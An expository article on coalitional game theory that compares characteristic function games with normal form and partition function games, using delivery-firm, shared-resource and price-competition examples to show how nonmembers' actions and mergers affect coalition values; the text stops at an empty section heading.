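# When a Coalition's Value Can Be Treated as Independent of Outsiders: Characteristic Function Games and Normal Form Games in Multiagent Modelling

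## What do the two models assume about agents outside a coalition?

Coalitional game theory is the study of agents who can gain by acting together. An agent is any decision-maker with its own interests, such as a person, a company, or a piece of software that negotiates for a company. The theory covers which groups will form and how their members will share the proceeds. Before using it, a modeller has to decide how much to record about the agents who stay outside a group.

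Delivery companies are a concrete example. Mak, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Coalitional Bargaining via Reinforcement Learning*, cite UK government figures indicating that lorries use only 61% of their weight capacity and drive 30% of their distance empty. Companies can cut their costs by trading customers so that each lorry covers a compact area. Earlier research puts the savings at around 20–30%, but few companies have done this. Sandholm and Lesser (1997) had already studied the problem in *Coalitions among computationally bounded agents*, running their experiments on routing data from five real dispatch centres.

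Mak and colleagues work through a small example with three firms, each with one depot and three customers. Every delivery earns 1, and the cost of a route is its length. Working alone, the firms make profits of 1.58, 2.00 and 2.07, or 5.65 in total. If all three pool their deliveries, the total rises by 0.88 to 6.53. If only two firms pool, firms 1 and 2 could gain 0.76, firms 1 and 3 could gain 0.24, and firms 2 and 3 could gain only 0.01 because their routes have little useful overlap.

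### The characteristic function game

A coalition is a set of agents that coordinate their actions and pool what they earn. A single agent counts as a coalition, so three firms can form seven coalitions: $\{1\}$, $\{2\}$, $\{3\}$, $\{1,2\}$, $\{1,3\}$, $\{2,3\}$ and $\{1,2,3\}$. The coalition of all the agents is called the grand coalition. A coalition structure is a division of all the agents into coalitions that do not overlap. Three firms have five possible coalition structures: all three alone, two together and the third alone (three ways), and all three together.

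A characteristic function game (CFG) consists of a set $N$ of agents and a function $v$ that gives each coalition $S$ one number, its value $v(S)$. By convention, the empty set has value 0. The delivery gains above form a CFG: $v$ is 0 for each firm alone, 0.76, 0.24 and 0.01 for the pairs, and 0.88 for the grand coalition. The model dates from von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1944 book, and *From Necklaces to Coalitions* (2026) notes that most research on coalition formation still uses it.

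One number per coalition is enough only under transferable utility, the assumption that members can divide the coalition's value freely among themselves. This assumption suits delivery firms because they can pay each other. *Computational Coalition Formation*, by Elkind, Rahwan and Jennings, gives an example where it fails. When researchers at different universities write a paper together, each gets credit towards promotion from their own employer and cannot transfer that credit to a co-author.

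A coalition's value, $v(S)$, is the result of a planning problem. Sandholm, Larson and colleagues (1999), in *Coalition structure generation with worst case guarantees*, split coalition formation into three activities: dividing the agents into coalitions, solving each coalition's joint problem, and sharing out the value. The second activity produces $v(S)$, which may be the profit from the best possible plan or from the best plan the agents could find with limited computing time. For the delivery firms, finding each coalition's value requires solving a separate routing problem.

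The value $v(\{1,2\}) = 0.76$ does not depend on firm 3. This holds by construction in the instance from Mak and colleagues, where revenue per delivery is fixed and cost is straight-line distance, so firm 3 cannot lengthen another firm's route or take its customers. On real roads and in a competitive market, firm 3 could do both.

Three ideas from the theory of CFGs come up constantly. A game is superadditive if two separate coalitions never lose in total by merging:

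$$v(S \cup T) \ge v(S) + v(T) \quad \text{for all } S, T \text{ with no common member.}$$

The usual argument for expecting superadditivity is that merged coalitions can always keep doing what they did apart. Sandholm and colleagues reply that merging can bring communication overhead, antitrust penalties and a harder planning problem. When a game is not superadditive, finding the coalition structure $P$ with the highest total value $\sum_{S \in P} v(S)$ requires a search, called coalition structure generation. The delivery game is superadditive, so the grand coalition achieves the highest total value.

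The core is the set of divisions of the grand coalition's value that no coalition could improve on by leaving. If $x_i$ is agent $i$'s share, a division is in the core when

$$\sum_{i \in N} x_i = v(N) \quad \text{and} \quad \sum_{i \in S} x_i \ge v(S) \text{ for every coalition } S.$$

An equal split of 0.88 gives each delivery firm 0.29, which fails the test because firms 1 and 2 would get 0.59 between them but can make 0.76 without firm 3. Some games have no core division. For example, if any two of three agents can earn 1 and all three together also earn only 1, every division leaves some pair with at most 2/3, and that pair does better by leaving.

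The Shapley value pays each agent its average marginal contribution over all orders of joining. With $S_\pi(i)$ for the agents who come before $i$ in order $\pi$,

$$\varphi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\pi} \left[ v(S_\pi(i) \cup \{i\}) - v(S_\pi(i)) \right].$$

Firm 3 adds nothing in the two orders where it comes first, 0.24 when it follows firm 1 alone, 0.01 when it follows firm 2 alone, and 0.12 in the two orders where it comes last. Its share is the average over the six orders, about 0.08. Firms 1 and 2 get about 0.46 and 0.34, and this division is in the core. Averaging over orders is also the only rule that distributes the whole value, gives nothing to agents who never contribute, gives interchangeable agents equal shares, and gives each agent the same total whether two games are treated separately or combined into one.

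Both the core and the Shapley value treat $v(S)$ as an amount that $S$ is sure to get. The core compares a coalition's share with what the coalition would get if it left, and this comparison depends on the assumption that the remaining agents cannot change what the coalition would get.

### Putting the nonmembers back

A normal form game (NFG) consists of a set $N$ of agents, together with a set $A_i$ of possible actions and a payoff function $u_i$ for each agent $i$. The payoff function assigns a number to every combination of all agents' actions.

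In an invented example, three delivery firms share a loading yard, and each chooses to load in the morning or at night. A firm earns 12 for loading in the morning and 6 for loading at night. Each firm that loads in the morning leaves a backlog that costs each of the other two firms 2, whenever they load. There are eight combinations of actions with three payoffs each, so the game takes 24 numbers to write down. If Firm 1 loads in the morning, it earns 12 when both others load at night, 10 when one does and 8 when neither does.

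In an NFG a coalition $S$ chooses a combination of actions $a_S$ for its members while the nonmembers, the agents outside it, choose $a_{-S}$. The coalition's total payoff is

$$u_S(a_S, a_{-S}) = \sum_{i \in S} u_i(a_S, a_{-S}).$$

If this total changes when the nonmembers act differently but the coalition does not, there is an externality from actions. The yard has one, worth up to 4 to firm 1.

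Sandholm and colleagues framed the choice between the two models in a passage that much later work relies on. In a CFG, they write, "each coalition's value is independent of nonmembers' actions". In general it need not be, and they describe three ways in which it can fail:

- Agents share a resource. Once nonmembers are using part of it, too little remains for the coalition to carry out its plan at the lowest cost. The externality is negative.
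- Goals conflict. By pursuing their own goals, nonmembers move the world further from the state the coalition wants. This externality is negative as well.
- Goals partly overlap. Nonmembers move the world closer to what the coalition wants, and the coalition can finish the job at less expense. This externality is positive.

According to the journal version, normal form games (NFGs) can represent all of these, and characteristic function games (CFGs) are a strict subset of NFGs, though one that covers many real problems. The passage first appeared, in nearly the same words, as a footnote in the 1998 conference version, *Anytime Coalition Structure Generation with Worst Case Guarantees*, by Sandholm, Larson and colleagues. The later version moved it into the main text and added that nonmembers must affect neither a coalition's payoff nor its possible actions.

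The claim that CFGs are a strict subset of NFGs is best read as a claim about the situations each can describe. An NFG is a table of individual payoffs and a CFG is a list of group totals, so one is not literally a kind of the other. But an NFG can describe any situation that a CFG describes faithfully, with joining a coalition as one of the actions, while some situations that an NFG can describe have no faithful CFG.

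The partition function game (PFG) lies between the two models, since a coalition's value may depend on how the nonmembers have grouped themselves. Thrall and Lucas (1963), in *N‐person games in partition function form*, introduced it as a generalisation of von Neumann and Morgenstern's model. They kept the assumption that agents can pay each other and worked out the results for all games with up to three players. Lucas and Maceli (1977), in *Discrete Partition Function Games*, credit the idea to Thrall. By then it was one of several dozen reformulations of von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1944 theory, and Lucas and Maceli judged that none was satisfactory for every application.

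A PFG assigns a value $w(S; P)$ to each embedded coalition, which is a coalition $S$ together with the coalition structure $P$ it sits in. Three agents have ten embedded coalitions: three in the structure where everyone is alone, two in each of the three structures with a pair, and one in the grand coalition. *On Representing Coalitional Games with Externalities* (Michalak, Rahwan and colleagues, 2009) gives an example with all ten values.

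| Coalition structure | Values of its coalitions, in the order listed |
|---|---|
| $\{1\}, \{2\}, \{3\}$ | 11.1, 9.9, 15 |
| $\{1,2\}, \{3\}$ | 18, 10 |
| $\{1,3\}, \{2\}$ | 12, 8 |
| $\{2,3\}, \{1\}$ | 13, 9 |
| $\{1,2,3\}$ | 12 |

Agent 3 on its own is worth 15 when the other two agents are separate and 10 when they form a coalition, but a CFG can give it only one value. With three agents, each pair appears in only one structure, as does the grand coalition, so their values can't vary in this way. A three-agent PFG therefore reduces to a CFG exactly when each single agent has the same value in both structures where it is alone, which isn't true of any agent in this game.

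A PFG still omits the agents' actions. For example, it includes a value for agent 3 when agents 1 and 2 work together, but it doesn't specify what agents 1 and 2 do to produce that value or what else they could have done.

### Two meanings of "externality"

That omission matters because the literature uses one word for two different effects. For Sandholm and colleagues an externality comes from what nonmembers do. Rahwan, Michalak and colleagues (2012), in *Anytime coalition structure generation in multi-agent systems with positive or negative externalities*, define it as the change in a coalition's value when two other coalitions merge. If merging two coalitions of $P'$, neither of them $S$, produces the structure $P$, the externality on $S$ is

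$$\varepsilon = w(S; P) - w(S; P').$$

In the table above, the merger of agents 1 and 2 imposes an externality of −5 on agent 3. The externality can also depend on which agents merge. In a four-agent example from Rahwan and colleagues, agent 1 is worth 1 when everyone is alone or when agents 2 and 3 merge, 0.5 when agents 3 and 4 merge, and 0 when agents 2 and 4 merge.

The first kind of externality can be present without the second, as the yard example shows. A firm on its own loads in the morning, since 12 beats 6 whatever the others choose. If firms 2 and 3 merge, the merged company takes into account the backlog its two halves inflict on each other. But moving one half to the night shift would give up 6 to save the other half 2, so both halves still load in the morning. Firm 1 therefore earns 8 both before and after the merger. By symmetry, the same holds for the other firms, so the externality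 from mergers is zero. The others' choice of shift still affects firm 1, which would earn 12 if they loaded at night.

This yard is a CFG under the merger definition, with a value of 8 for each firm, 16 for each pair and 24 for all three, but not under Sandholm and colleagues' wording, because those values depend on what the nonmembers are doing. The difference matters in practice if something other than a merger changes the nonmembers' behaviour, such as a new toll on morning traffic or a competitor who is willing to lose money to do damage. The value of 8 is then wrong, and none of the values in the PFG could be used to detect the error.

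The reverse case, in which nonmembers' mergers affect a coalition but their actions do not, cannot arise if merging counts as an action. If nothing nonmembers do can affect the coalition, then regrouping cannot affect it either.

The two effects can also have opposite signs. If the night payoff at the yard rises from 6 to 11 and nothing else changes, a firm on its own still prefers the morning, 12 to 11. A merged pair now loses only 1 for each half it moves to the night shift and raises the other half's payoff by 2, so it moves both. Firm 1's value rises from 8 to 12. Crowding at the yard is a negative externality in the sense of the 1999 passage, but the merger has a positive externality of 4 on firm 1.

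Rahwan and colleagues restate the older examples in their own terms and place systems with shared resources among the games with negative externalities, where no merger ever benefits an outsider. They argue that agents who form a coalition and then consume more than before leave less for everybody else. This is true when the agents do consume more. But the yard with the better night shift is a shared resource whose users consume less of it in the morning after merging, which leaves more for outsiders, so the classification is wrong for such cases.

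Elkind and colleagues move from one meaning to the other in a single sentence, writing that a coalition's productivity may depend on the coalition structure and glossing this as "it may be influenced by the actions of non-members". Michalak and colleagues criticise the merger definition for a different reason, which is that it makes the size of an externality depend on how the structure came about. In their five-agent example, the coalition $\{1,2\}$ is worth 9 once agents 3, 4 and 5 are together. If agent 3 joined last, the value was 7 before the merger and the externality is +2. If agent 4 joined last, the value was 10 and the externality is −1, although the final structure is the same. They argue that the designer of a multiagent system often cares only about which coalitions exist, and they propose measuring each coalition's direct influence on the others against a baseline of no influence.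 This is much closer to the 1999 idea, but it still attributes the influence to coalitions and leaves out the actions that produce it.

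## How is a coalition's value computed when nonmembers can affect it?

An NFG does not specify coalition values. To compute them, a modeller has to assume what the nonmembers will do, and different assumptions can give different CFGs from the same NFG. Aumann (1961), in *The Core of a Cooperative Game Without Side Payments*, derives a characteristic function from the normal form and an explicit definition of when a coalition can achieve a payoff. Kohlberg and Neyman (2021), in *Cooperative strategic games*, call the step from actions to coalition values arbitrary.

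A small game shows how far apart the answers can be. Three agents draw on a shared resource, such as a fishing ground. Agent $i$ takes an amount $x_i$ between 0 and 12 and earns

$$x_i(12 - X), \qquad X = x_1 + x_2 + x_3.$$

The more everyone takes, the less each unit is worth, and once the total passes 12 each unit is worth less than nothing.

Suppose the agents have formed $k$ coalitions, and each coalition picks the total draw $q$ that earns it most, given what the others take. If the others take $R$, the coalition earns $q(12 - R - q)$. This is largest when $q = 12 - R - q$, which means that the coalition takes exactly as much as remains afterwards. The remainder is the same for everyone, so all the coalitions take the same amount. Then $q = 12 - kq$, which gives $q = 12/(k+1)$, and each coalition earns

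$$\frac{144}{(k+1)^2}.$$

This is mathematically the same as the Cournot oligopoly, the textbook model of firms that choose how much of an identical good to produce. Ray and Vohra (2013), in *Coalition Formation*, give the general formula and point out that a coalition's value depends only on how many coalitions there are, not on which agents belong to it.

Three separate agents each take 3 and earn 9. If two of them merge, the pair and the remaining agent each take 4 and earn 16. The third agent therefore gains 7 from the merger, a positive externality. The pair's 16 is less than the 18 its members earned separately. If all three merge, the grand coalition takes 6 and earns 36.

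So a single agent is worth 9 or 16, depending on its neighbours. It is worth 0 if they are out to ruin it.

### Planning for the worst

The oldest rule is von Neumann and Morgenstern's. A coalition's value is the most that its members can guarantee themselves, whatever the nonmembers do:

$$v(S) = \max_{\sigma_S} \min_{\sigma_{-S}} u_S(\sigma_S, \sigma_{-S}).$$

Here $\sigma_S$ is a joint plan for the members (who may randomise together), $\sigma_{-S}$ is a joint plan for the nonmembers, and $u_S$ is the coalition's expected total payoff.

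The rule makes sense in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, so nonmembers do best for themselves by harming the coalition as much as they can. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the coalition can guarantee itself a certain amount and the nonmembers can hold it to that amount, so neither side has a reason to plan differently.

Most games are not zero-sum. To handle these, von Neumann and Morgenstern added a fictitious player whose payoff is minus the total of everyone else's, which makes the enlarged game zero-sum (Chan 2024, *Implementations of Cooperative Games Under Non-Cooperative Solution Concepts*). If the fictitious player is grouped with the nonmembers, together they gain exactly what the coalition loses, so they have a joint incentive to hurt the coalition. But in the resource game, the real nonmembers would be wrecking the resource for the benefit of an agent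 who doesn't exist. Chan reports that the resulting functions were never used much as analytic tools.

Later theorists dropped the device and kept the pessimism. Aumann, building on joint work with Bezalel Peleg, distinguished two versions, which now go by the names alpha and beta:

$$v^\alpha(S) = \max_{a_S} \min_{a_{-S}} u_S(a_S, a_{-S}), \qquad v^\beta(S) = \min_{a_{-S}} \max_{a_S} u_S(a_S, a_{-S}).$$

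Chander (2010), in *Cores of games with positive externalities*, explains the difference between the alpha and beta values by who moves first. Under alpha, the coalition moves first, and the nonmembers see its choice before picking the most damaging reply. Under beta, the nonmembers commit first and the coalition replies. The coalition does at least as well when it moves second, so $v^\alpha(S) \le v^\beta(S)$.

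Suppose a delivery firm and its rival each choose one of two loading bays, and the firm earns 1 if it has a bay to itself and 0 otherwise. If the firm chooses first, a hostile rival picks the same bay and the firm earns 0. If the rival chooses first, the firm takes the other bay and earns 1. If both can toss a coin in secret, the order no longer matters, because the firm can guarantee itself an average of 1/2 and the rival can hold it to that. By the minimax theorem, alpha and beta are equal in every finite game with randomisation and transferable utility. Aumann showed that they can still differ when coalition members cannot transfer payoffs.

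In the resource game, both rules give every coalition except the grand coalition a value of 0. Nonmembers can always take a total of 12, after which the coalition can do no better than take nothing. They cannot push its value below 0, because the coalition can always take nothing. The grand coalition has no nonmembers and is worth 36.

The problem with the alpha value is that it can assume nonmembers will harm themselves to hurt the coalition. Suppose a pair takes 4. The third agent's best reply is to take 4 as well and earn 16. The alpha value of 0 assumes that it will take 12 instead, which gives the pair a payoff of −16 and the third agent −48. Ray and Vohra make the same complaint about Cournot firms, arguing that it is hard to see why a cartel should expect its rivals to flood the market and destroy their own profits. They call the construction "ad hoc, if not unreasonable" when there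 are externalities.

Kohlberg and Neyman show that the rule also doesn't account for how much a threat hurts the agent who makes it. Player 1 chooses Up or Down and player 2 chooses Left or Right. Up gives players 1 and 2 payoffs of 1 and 5 if player 2 goes Left, or 2 and 4 if player 2 goes Right. Down gives both of them 0. Player 1 can guarantee 1, player 2 can guarantee 0, and together they can make 6, so the Shapley value is 3.5 for player 1 and 2.5 for player 2. Player 2's guarantee is only 0 because player 1 might go Down, although player 1's own guarantee of 1 comes from going Up. The rule lets player 1 use one action for defence and another for attack. If Down against Left gave player 1 −1 instead of 0, the attack would hurt player 1 more, but both guarantees and the Shapley value would stay the same.

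To address this problem, John Harsanyi measured a coalition by the largest lead over the nonmembers that it can guarantee, where the lead is its own total minus theirs. In the first version of the example, player 1 can guarantee a lead of 0, and the players split the 6 equally. In the second version, the lead falls to −1 and the split moves to 2.5 and 3.5, so the extra cost reduces the share of the player who makes the threat. In the resource game, each side would threaten to take 6, and both would then earn nothing, so the lead is 0 for every nonempty coalition except the grand one. These leads do not form a CFG, because a CFG gives the empty coalition a value of 0. A coalition's lead is always the negative of its nonmembers' lead, so the empty coalition's lead in the resource game is −36.

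Worst-case values are clearly useful as a lower bound. If nonmembers might be saboteurs, or if a designer has to promise a minimum, the alpha value is the one to report. Aumann also proved that alpha and beta always produce superadditive games, which is not guaranteed under the rules that follow.

### Letting nonmembers look after themselves

The other main approach is to assume that nonmembers pursue their own payoffs. The prediction is then a Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no player could do better by changing only its own choice. A coalition counts as one player. The modeller must also specify how the nonmembers group themselves, and the two standard assumptions are called gamma and delta.

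Under gamma each nonmember acts singly. Chander defines $v^\gamma(S)$ as the coalition's total $u_S(a^*)$ at a combination of actions $a^*$ that satisfies

$$u_S(a^*) \ge u_S(a_S, a^*_{-S}) \ \text{ for all } a_S, \qquad u_j(a^*) \ge u_j(a_j, a^*_{-j}) \ \text{ for all } a_j \text{ and each } j \notin S.$$

If there are several such equilibria, Chander chooses the one that gives the coalition the highest payoff. He and Henry Tulkens first used the rule in an earlier model of pollution. The rule is appealing because any harm the coalition suffers is a by-product of other agents pursuing their own interests. Chander calls this noncooperation, as opposed to the "war" that nonmembers wage under alpha and beta.

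Under delta the nonmembers merge into a single coalition. In the notation of partition function games the two rules are

$$v^\gamma(S) = w(S; \{S\} \cup \{\{j\} : j \notin S\}), \qquad v^\delta(S) = w(S; \{S, N \setminus S\}).$$

Chander proves that $v^\beta(S) \le v^\gamma(S)$. The gamma value is the coalition's payoff when it best replies to the nonmembers' equilibrium strategies, while the beta value is its payoff when it best replies to the strategies that hurt it most. For the same reason, the delta value is at least as high as the beta value. Whether gamma or delta is higher depends on whether mergers have positive or negative externalities.

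| Rule | What nonmembers do | One agent | Two agents | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | Reply with the most damaging action | 0 | 0 | 36 |
| Beta | Commit first to the most damaging action | 0 | 0 | 36 |
| Gamma | Act singly, each for itself | 9 | 16 | 36 |
| Delta | Merge and act for their joint benefit | 16 | 16 | 36 |

These four methods give three different CFGs for the same NFG. But in the original loading yard, where night loading has a payoff of 6, all four give the same values, because loading in the morning is both what the other firms prefer and the worst they can do to an outsider.

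The three single-agent values in the delta row add up to 48, more than the resource can yield under any plan. Each 16 is correct for an agent whose two neighbours have merged, but the three agents cannot all be in that position at once. A coalition structure generation algorithm given these values would keep all the agents separate because their values total 48, although they would actually earn 27. Gamma gives the correct total for three separate agents, but it values a pair plus a single agent at 16 + 9 = 25 when they would actually earn 32. It therefore wrongly ranks that structure below three separate agents.

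The names gamma and delta go back to Hart and Kurz (1983), *Endogenous Formation of Coalitions*, and the original definitions are a little narrower than the formulas above. Abe (2019), *Stable Coalition Structures*, states them explicitly. In both models, each agent announces the coalition it wants to be in. In the gamma model, a coalition forms only if all its members announce it, so a single defection splits it into separate agents. In the delta model, agents who make the same announcement stay together even if another agent they named announces a different coalition. For example, if agents 1 and 2 announce $\{1,2,3\}$ and agent 3 announces $\{2,3\}$, all three end up alone in the gamma model, while agents 1 and 2 stay together in the delta model.

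Under both gamma and delta, when agents leave their coalitions, only the partners they leave behind are affected. In an example of Abe's, eight agents start in the coalitions $\{1,2,3\}$, $\{4,5,6\}$ and $\{7,8\}$, and agents 3 and 4 leave to form a pair. Agents 1, 2, 5 and 6 end up alone under gamma, while $\{1,2\}$ and $\{5,6\}$ stay together under delta. Agents 7 and 8 stay together in both cases. The table covers the case where a coalition leaves the grand coalition, so the nonmembers are either all alone (gamma) or all together (delta).

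This suggests that one way to choose between the rules is to look at the contract. Gamma fits a joint venture that lapses when any partner withdraws, and delta fits one that continues with whoever remains. But the remaining partners can usually renegotiate, so their preferences also matter. If one agent leaves the grand coalition in the resource game, the other two together earn 16 if they stay in a coalition and 18 if they separate. They would separate, so gamma's 9 is the better forecast of what the agent who left would earn.

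The opposite happens in Eric Maskin's three-player public goods example, which Chander discusses. Any two players can produce the good and earn 12, 13 or 14 together, depending on the pair. The player left out enjoys the good for free, which is worth 9, and if nobody cooperates everybody gets 0. A single player's value is 0 under gamma and 9 under delta. The two remaining players gain at least 12 by merging, which favours delta.

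Chander nevertheless defends gamma for such cases. He treats coalition formation as a game that repeats until a coalition forms, with each player hoping that the other two will merge. He argues that if the core computed from gamma values is not empty, then in equilibrium two players deserted by the third would not cooperate with each other, so nobody deserts. This argument depends on repetition, because in a single round of bargaining the two remaining players would give up 12 or more and get nothing in return.

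Alpha and beta also have a second meaning that is easy to confuse with the first. Hart and Kurz applied the worst-case idea to coalition structures, so the nonmembers' possible reactions are the ways they can regroup rather than the actions they can take. In the resource game, a single agent is then guaranteed 9, the lower of its two equilibrium values, whereas the worst case over actions gave it 0.

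### Averaging over beliefs

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *Partition function form games with probabilistic beliefs*, let the coalition be unsure how the nonmembers will organise. It assigns a probability $h_S(P)$ to each coalition structure $P$ that contains it, and its value is the average

$$v^h(S) = \sum_{P \ni S} h_S(P)\, w(S; P).$$

Gamma is the special case in which the coalition is certain that all the nonmembers will be separate, and delta is the case in which it is certain that they will merge. In the resource game, a single agent who thinks the other two will merge with probability $p$ has the value $9 + 7p$. A pair is worth 16 whatever it believes, since a lone nonmember has no one to merge with. An agent who receives an equal third of the 36 would expect to gain by leaving once $p$ exceeds 3/7, so a small change in belief can change whether leaving seems worthwhile.

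One reason to assign probabilities to the ways nonmembers might organise is that real agents cannot work out what everyone else will do. Ten nonmembers can divide themselves up in 115,975 ways, so a rough probability is a reasonable substitute for predicting which division will form. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos obtain their results for symmetric games, in which coalitions of the same size in the same structure have the same value. When mergers help outsiders, they also require that, as the number of players grows, a coalition puts less weight on the structures most favourable to it, which are those with only a few large coalitions. They justify this requirement on the grounds that many agents are hard to coordinate.

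Lekeas and Stamatopoulos note that the beliefs do not have to be correct. This makes the rule flexible but also hard to refute, since any value from 9 to 16 is right for some $p$. If $p$ is 1/2, the agent is worth 12.5, which it does not earn in either structure. That is fine for an agent who cares only about averages, but a planner cannot use it to tell whether the agent can cover a cost of 12. Two coalitions may also hold beliefs that cannot both be true, which is how delta reached its total of 48.

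Lekeas and Stamatopoulos mention two alternatives that leave less to opinion. The first is recursive. The coalition solves the game that its departure leaves among the nonmembers and uses the answer. For a single agent in the resource game, this gives $p = 0$ and a value of 9, because the other two would rather separate. The second lets the departing coalition commit to its action before the nonmembers choose theirs. If a pair commits to taking 6, the third agent takes 3 and the pair earns 18, compared with 16 under simultaneous choice. A single agent that commits to 6 against two separate agents earns 12 instead of 9. So the value depends on the order of moves as well as on the grouping, and an NFG with simultaneous choices doesn't settle the order.

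Ray and Vohra call forecasting how outsiders will organise "the prediction problem". They regard the assumptions needed to reduce a normal form game to a characteristic function game as "heroic", and advise stopping at the intermediate step, the partition function game.

### Composite games

Chan derives a PFG from an NFG by solving one composite game for each coalition structure $P$, so three agents require five composite games. In the composite game for $P$, each coalition is a single player whose actions are all the combinations of its members' actions and whose payoff is the sum of its members' payoffs. All the composite games are solved by the same method, such as Nash equilibrium, and $w(S; P)$ is the payoff to coalition $S$ in the solution of the game for $P$. If a composite game has several solutions, they must all give the same payoffs, or the value is ambiguous. The NFG is an implementation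 of a given PFG or CFG when the values obtained this way match it.

For the resource game, the five composite games give 9 for each agent when all are separate, 16 for each coalition in the three structures with a pair, and 36 for the grand coalition. Gamma and delta each use only some of these values.

The choice of solution method matters as much as the NFG does. Chan compares worst-case play with Nash equilibrium in a market where firms compete on price. As a numerical example of his formulas, suppose that customers buy $14 - p$ units at price $p$, and that three firms have unit costs of 2, 4 and 6. In Nash equilibrium, the firm with the lowest cost serves the whole market at a price equal to the lowest cost among its rivals. Firm 1 alone sells 10 units at 4 and earns 20. A coalition of firms 1 and 2 charges 6 and earns 32, while a coalition of firms 1 and 3 still earns 20. All three together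 charge the monopoly price of 8 and earn 36. Coalitions without firm 1 earn nothing. The Shapley value gives the firms about 27.3, 7.3 and 1.3 respectively. Under worst-case play, every coalition except the grand coalition is worth 0, since rivals could always undercut it, and the Shapley value gives each firm 12 despite their different costs.

Chan then proves four theorems about which games have an implementation. The theorems use superadditivity. A PFG is superadditive if two coalitions never lose in total by merging while the rest of the structure stays the same, and strictly superadditive if they always gain.

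1. Every strictly superadditive PFG has an implementation under Nash equilibrium.
2. Every superadditive CFG has one under Nash equilibrium, even if some mergers bring no gain.
3. Every strictly superadditive PFG has one under rationalizability, a weaker method that only excludes actions no player could defend if all the players are known to be rational.
4. Every superadditive PFG has one under trembling-hand perfect equilibrium, a stricter method that keeps only equilibria robust to small mistakes.

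The proofs build the NFG directly. Each agent's action is to name a coalition that it belongs to, and the payoffs make naming $S$ the best joint action for the members of $S$ whatever anyone else does. Take two agents who earn 0 apart and 4 together. One of the games from Chan's construction is this, with agent 1's payoff first:

| | Agent 2 names $\{2\}$ | Agent 2 names $\{1,2\}$ |
|---|---|---|
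| Agent 1 names $\{1\}$ | 0, 0 | 3, −4 |
| Agent 1 names $\{1,2\}$ | −4, 3 | 2, 2 |

This game is a prisoner's dilemma. When the agents act separately, each does better by naming only itself, whatever the other does, so both earn 0. When they act as one player, the possible totals are 0, −1, −1 and 4, and they choose 4. The values computed from the composite games are therefore the same as those used to construct the original game.

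The second theorem covers only CFGs because two coalitions may gain nothing by merging. The merged player is then indifferent between acting as one coalition and acting as two, so the composite game has several Nash equilibria. Everyone else earns the same in all of these equilibria in a CFG, but may earn different amounts in a PFG. Since this leaves the others' values in a PFG not well defined, the fourth theorem needs the stricter method to pick one equilibrium.

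Superadditivity is sufficient but not necessary for an implementation. The resource game comes from an NFG by construction, but its pair earns 16, less than the 18 its members earned apart. Chan calls weak superadditivity "a minimal property to expect", for the usual reason that merged coalitions can keep doing what they did apart. Repeating their actions would preserve their payoff if the nonmembers also repeated theirs, but in the resource game the nonmember doesn't. A merged pair that expected the third agent to keep taking 3 would cut its own draw from 6 to 4.5. The third agent would respond by taking more, and each side would end up taking 4. Chan's Cournot example has the same feature when the firms' costs are close together.

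### Are CFGs a strict subset of NFGs?

Sandholm and colleagues' statement that they are has several readings, and they do not stand or fall together.

The modeller needs a coalition's payoff to be independent of nonmembers' actions only in the sense that nonmembers cannot change it without the coalition's agreement. Requiring that no coalition's payoff in an NFG ever depend on what nonmembers do is too strong to be useful. A single agent is a coalition, so each agent's payoff would depend on its own action alone. The best total for any coalition would then be the sum of what its members could get separately, and nobody would gain by cooperating. The delivery firms from the earlier example do gain, because firm 2 can take over one of firm 1's customers, which changes firm 1's payoff.

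In a second reading, based on Chan's composite games, a CFG belongs to the NFGs if some NFG implements it. The statement then holds for superadditive games, because the second theorem gives an implementation for every superadditive CFG. The resource game shows that the inclusion is strict, since its NFG yields a PFG in which a single agent has two different values.

Without superadditivity the inclusion fails. In a composite game the grand coalition can choose any combination of actions at all, including whatever the agents would have done in some other structure. Chander makes the same observation about strategic games in general. An implemented game therefore always satisfies

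$$v(N) \ge \sum_{S \in P} v(S) \quad \text{for every coalition structure } P.$$

Two agents might earn 5 each when they work alone and 8 together, because coordinating costs them 2. This game is a valid CFG, but no NFG implements it. Sandholm and colleagues wrote their paper for games that might be neither superadditive nor subadditive (in subadditive games, coalitions always do better apart). Searching for the best coalition structure is useful only when the grand coalition is not the best one, and no CFG of that kind has an implementation. In other CFGs that are not superadditive, some merger reduces total value but the grand coalition still does best. Chan's theorems do not settle which of those have an implementation.

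The statement can still be made true for the two agents if each names a coalition, as in Chan's construction, and they receive 4 each when both name the pair and 5 each otherwise. This NFG contains every fact in the CFG, including the loss from coordinating. The composite game for the pair nevertheless gives 10, because the merged player can name two separate coalitions and avoid the loss. A real merger could not avoid it, since the loss comes from merging itself and not from any action the merged agents take afterwards. So NFGs can describe every CFG once joining a coalition counts as an action, but they cannot generate every CFG by letting coalitions play as single players.

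Even a successful implementation does not show that nonmembers' actions are harmless. The price competition example has the same weakness as the loading yard. Firm 1 alone is worth 20 whether or not firms 2 and 3 merge, but it could earn no more than about 11 if firm 2 held its price at 3, below firm 2's cost of 4.

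## Under what conditions is the simple model exact?

A characteristic function game is exact if every coalition would earn its assigned value no matter how nonmembers organised themselves. Three conditions guarantee this, and each implies the next. The strongest is independence, which means that nothing nonmembers do can affect the coalition. The next is constant behaviour, which means that nonmembers can affect the coalition but treat it the same way however they are grouped. The weakest is that every externality from mergers is zero, which means that a coalition's value never changes when other coalitions merge. This last condition is also necessary, so a partition function game that fails it has no exact characteristic function game.

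### Independence

Suppose a coalition $S$ has formed and its members deal only with each other. Let $A_S$ be the set of joint plans open to them. Independence requires that nonmembers cannot change $A_S$ and that the coalition's payoff depends only on the plan it picks:

$$u_S(a_S, a_{-S}) = f_S(a_S) \quad \text{for every } a_S \in A_S \text{ and every } a_{-S}.$$

The set $A_S$ can include plans that no member could carry out alone, such as a swap of customers between two delivery firms.

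Under independence, the alpha, beta, gamma and delta values are all equal. Let $m$ be the highest value of $f_S$. Alpha and beta assume that nonmembers choose the most damaging action, but their actions don't affect the coalition's payoff, so both rules give $m$. Gamma and delta assume that the coalition makes its best reply to what nonmembers do, which also always earns $m$. The value is still $m$ under every other way of grouping the nonmembers, and therefore under any average over beliefs about how they will group. A modeller who has established independence does not need to choose among these rules.

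Nonmembers must be able to affect neither the coalition's payoff nor its options. A firm may earn the same from a loading bay no matter who else is in the yard, but it cannot use the bay if a rival's lorry is parked there. An NFG has fixed action sets, so it would represent the blocked bay as a low payoff. A planning program that computes $v(S)$ from a list of available plans would still count the plans that use the bay unless someone removed them.

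### Constant behaviour

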